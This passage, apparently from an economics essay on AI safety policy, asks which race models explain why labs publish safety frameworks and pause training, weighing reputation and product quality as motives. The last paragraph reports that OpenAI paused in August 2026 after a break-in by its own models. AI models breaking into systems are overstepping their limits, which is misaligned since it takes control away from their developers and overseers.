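Only Fudenberg and Koh's models produce restraint from profit-seeking firms without further assumptions, and that restraint is conditional, like the kind Anthropic and OpenAI describe. It requires a hazard above the lower cutoff and firms that agree on where the safety threshold lies and learn reasonably quickly what their rivals are doing. These conditions seem hard to meet for September 2023, when Anthropic published the first framework and few people thought existing models were close to causing a disaster. Below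 the cutoff, the models predict plain racing. Racing labs could still adopt a framework that takes little effort and does not slow them down, but the models would not explain why they bother.

Reputation is the obvious candidate. Suppose publishing a framework costs k and earns b in trust from customers, staff and governments, so labs publish if b is larger than k. Chinese developers may have a smaller b because they answer to different governments and already follow binding rules. This model reproduces the pattern of adoption by adding one number for each group of firms, so it could have reproduced almost any other pattern too.

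A simpler addition, based on Sutton's account, is to treat safety as part of the quality that customers pay for. Labs would then invest in safety for the same reason they invest in capability, and their spending on it would grow with the market. They would favour the kinds of safety that improve the product, as Trout's argument about underinvestment also implies. This would explain classifiers and careful product releases better than it would explain promises to pause.

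Pauses are a better test than published policies because labs lose training time when they pause. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed a break-in by its own models and test results that it could not explain away. In all of these race models, the firms either face no disaster or already know how the hazard depends on their choices, so they learn nothing from an incident. To reproduce the pause, a model would need labs that are unsure how dangerous their systems are and revise their estimates when something goes wrong.
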